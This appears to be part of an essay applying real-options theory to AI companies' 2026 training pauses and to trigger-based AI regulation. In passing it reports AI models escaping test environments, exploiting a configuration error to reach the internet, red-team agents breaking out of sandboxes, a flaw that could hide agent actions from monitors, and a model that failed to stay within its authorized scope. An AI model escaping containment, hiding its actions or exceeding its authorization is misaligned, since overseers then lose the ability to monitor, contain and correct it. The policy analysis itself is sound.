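Buhai's *Real Option AI* (2025) uses real-options theory to explain why AI companies alternate between long silences, bursts of small updates and rare major changes. In the paper's model, a company's technical standing and reputation vary at random, and only the company observes them exactly. The company can make a patch, such as a price cut or a minor adjustment to its AI model, which is cheap and easy to reverse. It can also make a pivot, such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse.

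The best plan has two triggers. The company patches when its standing falls to the lower trigger, pivots when its standing rises to the upper one, and waits in between. Each move resets its standing to a fixed target. The triggers satisfy the same value-matching and smooth-pasting conditions as the threshold for a single investment.

The company also chooses how often outsiders see its test results. Shortly before a major move, it announces a period of silence so that nobody can draw conclusions from the lack of news. Buyers adopt the product once their estimate of its quality passes a cutoff. Debt does not affect the timing of patches if a new owner could easily reverse them. It can distort the timing of pivots, but the loss is at most what a new owner would pay to switch course.

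Buhai sets out how researchers could test these predictions against release notes and published evaluations. If the predictions hold, outsiders learn least just before the move that is hardest to reverse. "Reversible" in this model refers only to the company's own costs, so a patch that the company could withdraw at little cost might still do lasting harm to someone else.

### Stops and restarts in 2026

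AI companies stopped work several times in 2026, which gives some evidence of what a later stop would look like. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI said it had paused one type of training for two weeks. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

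In September, another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

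Outsiders learned of the restart three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

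OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), so shelving one version did not stop the product line for long.

Anthropic's record shows how hard it is to commit to stopping. Its Responsible Scaling Policy once committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. The February 2026 version dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Adner and Levinthal would have expected this, since no head office stood above the company to enforce its rule. Yet in August, without the pledge, Anthropic announced that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several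 weeks.

In September, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. In terms of quasi-option value (QOV), a delay would bring much more useful information now than it would have in 2023.

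### What six weeks can buy

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was delaying its own next model, moving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by then. No particular incident prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, while smaller research projects continued.

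Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had also kept releasing products. Its shares rose by almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that a pause costs little, because index funds had to buy the newly listed shares that day.

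These episodes show that companies can stop for weeks and restart without difficulty. Bostrom's fear that a brief pause might become a permanent ban did not come true, though no company needed a government's permission to resume. The companies stopped during training or just before a release, when stopping is easiest, and none had to withdraw a system that customers already depended on.

A longer stop is much harder. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The extra year or two he wants is therefore longer than the usual lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research at once,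 try to negotiate, and resume only if the talks failed, as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". They disagree about how long safety research will take and whether China would agree to slow down, and pauses of a few weeks cannot settle either point.

### Should legislators wait?

In *The Value of Waiting*, an article for the think tank the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argues that legislators also hold a "regulatory real option", because they can act now or later. A law passed before the problems are clear may be a bad one, so its benefits have to make up for losing the chance to write a better one. He adds that American regulators can already act through consumer protection, product recalls and more than 500 federal rules, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

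The argument is valid but incomplete, because waiting can also be irreversible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how companies and customers come to depend on a technology while legislators wait, and then resist later controls. In the earlier example of the patient, waiting for a perfect test was better only if the chance of still being able to operate afterwards was above about 70 per cent. Legislators facing similar stakes should wait only if they are about as confident that they could still pass and enforce an effective law.

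Existing powers make waiting safer for harms that regulators can stop after they appear, but they would not help with published weights, which nobody can recall. Rinehart also writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but detection is useless if it comes too late to stop the danger. He acknowledges that waiting also leaves companies unsure what rules to expect. By Pindyck's reasoning, this uncertainty gives them a reason to postpone investment.

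### Laws that expire and laws that wait for a trigger

Legislators can make either mistake easier to correct. A law with an expiry date lapses unless they renew it, which limits the damage from a bad law but does not guarantee that the law will end. The United States Congress set an expiry date of 2005 for many surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act, then made most of them permanent in 2006. A temporary ban on AI training could instead lapse while the danger remained, because legislators could not agree to renew it.

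A law can also be written to take effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model reaching a certain level of capability. Legislators would then settle the rule while few people have an interest in opposing it, and companies would bear its cost only if the danger appeared. This partly answers Collingridge's dilemma.

Amodei's proposals for American law include such triggers. As Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them, a company that had built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait. Like Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, this would let the pace depend on what people learn. Authorities could also block the training or release of a model that reached a set capability level without matching safeguards. Anthropic is trying a 14-day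 version of the wait on itself, with an exemption for safety research. Tech Trenches points out that the company decides which research qualifies.

A trigger works only if someone can tell when it has been reached. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that companies often left their own thresholds vague. Anthropic had not yet defined the next level in its safety policy, and xAI had named its tests but not the scores that would require action. She recommends that developers report capabilities well before the level at which work must stop, so that there is time to respond.

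Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes that a government-run project pass formal checkpoints, where work continues only if developers give positive evidence that the next stage is safe. Under this rule, developers would have to stop if the evidence was unclear, whereas Adner and Levinthal's managers could always carry on because nobody could prove that their project would fail. But no test can prove a system completely safe, so someone would still have to decide how much evidence is enough, and a standard set too high would turn the pause into a ban.
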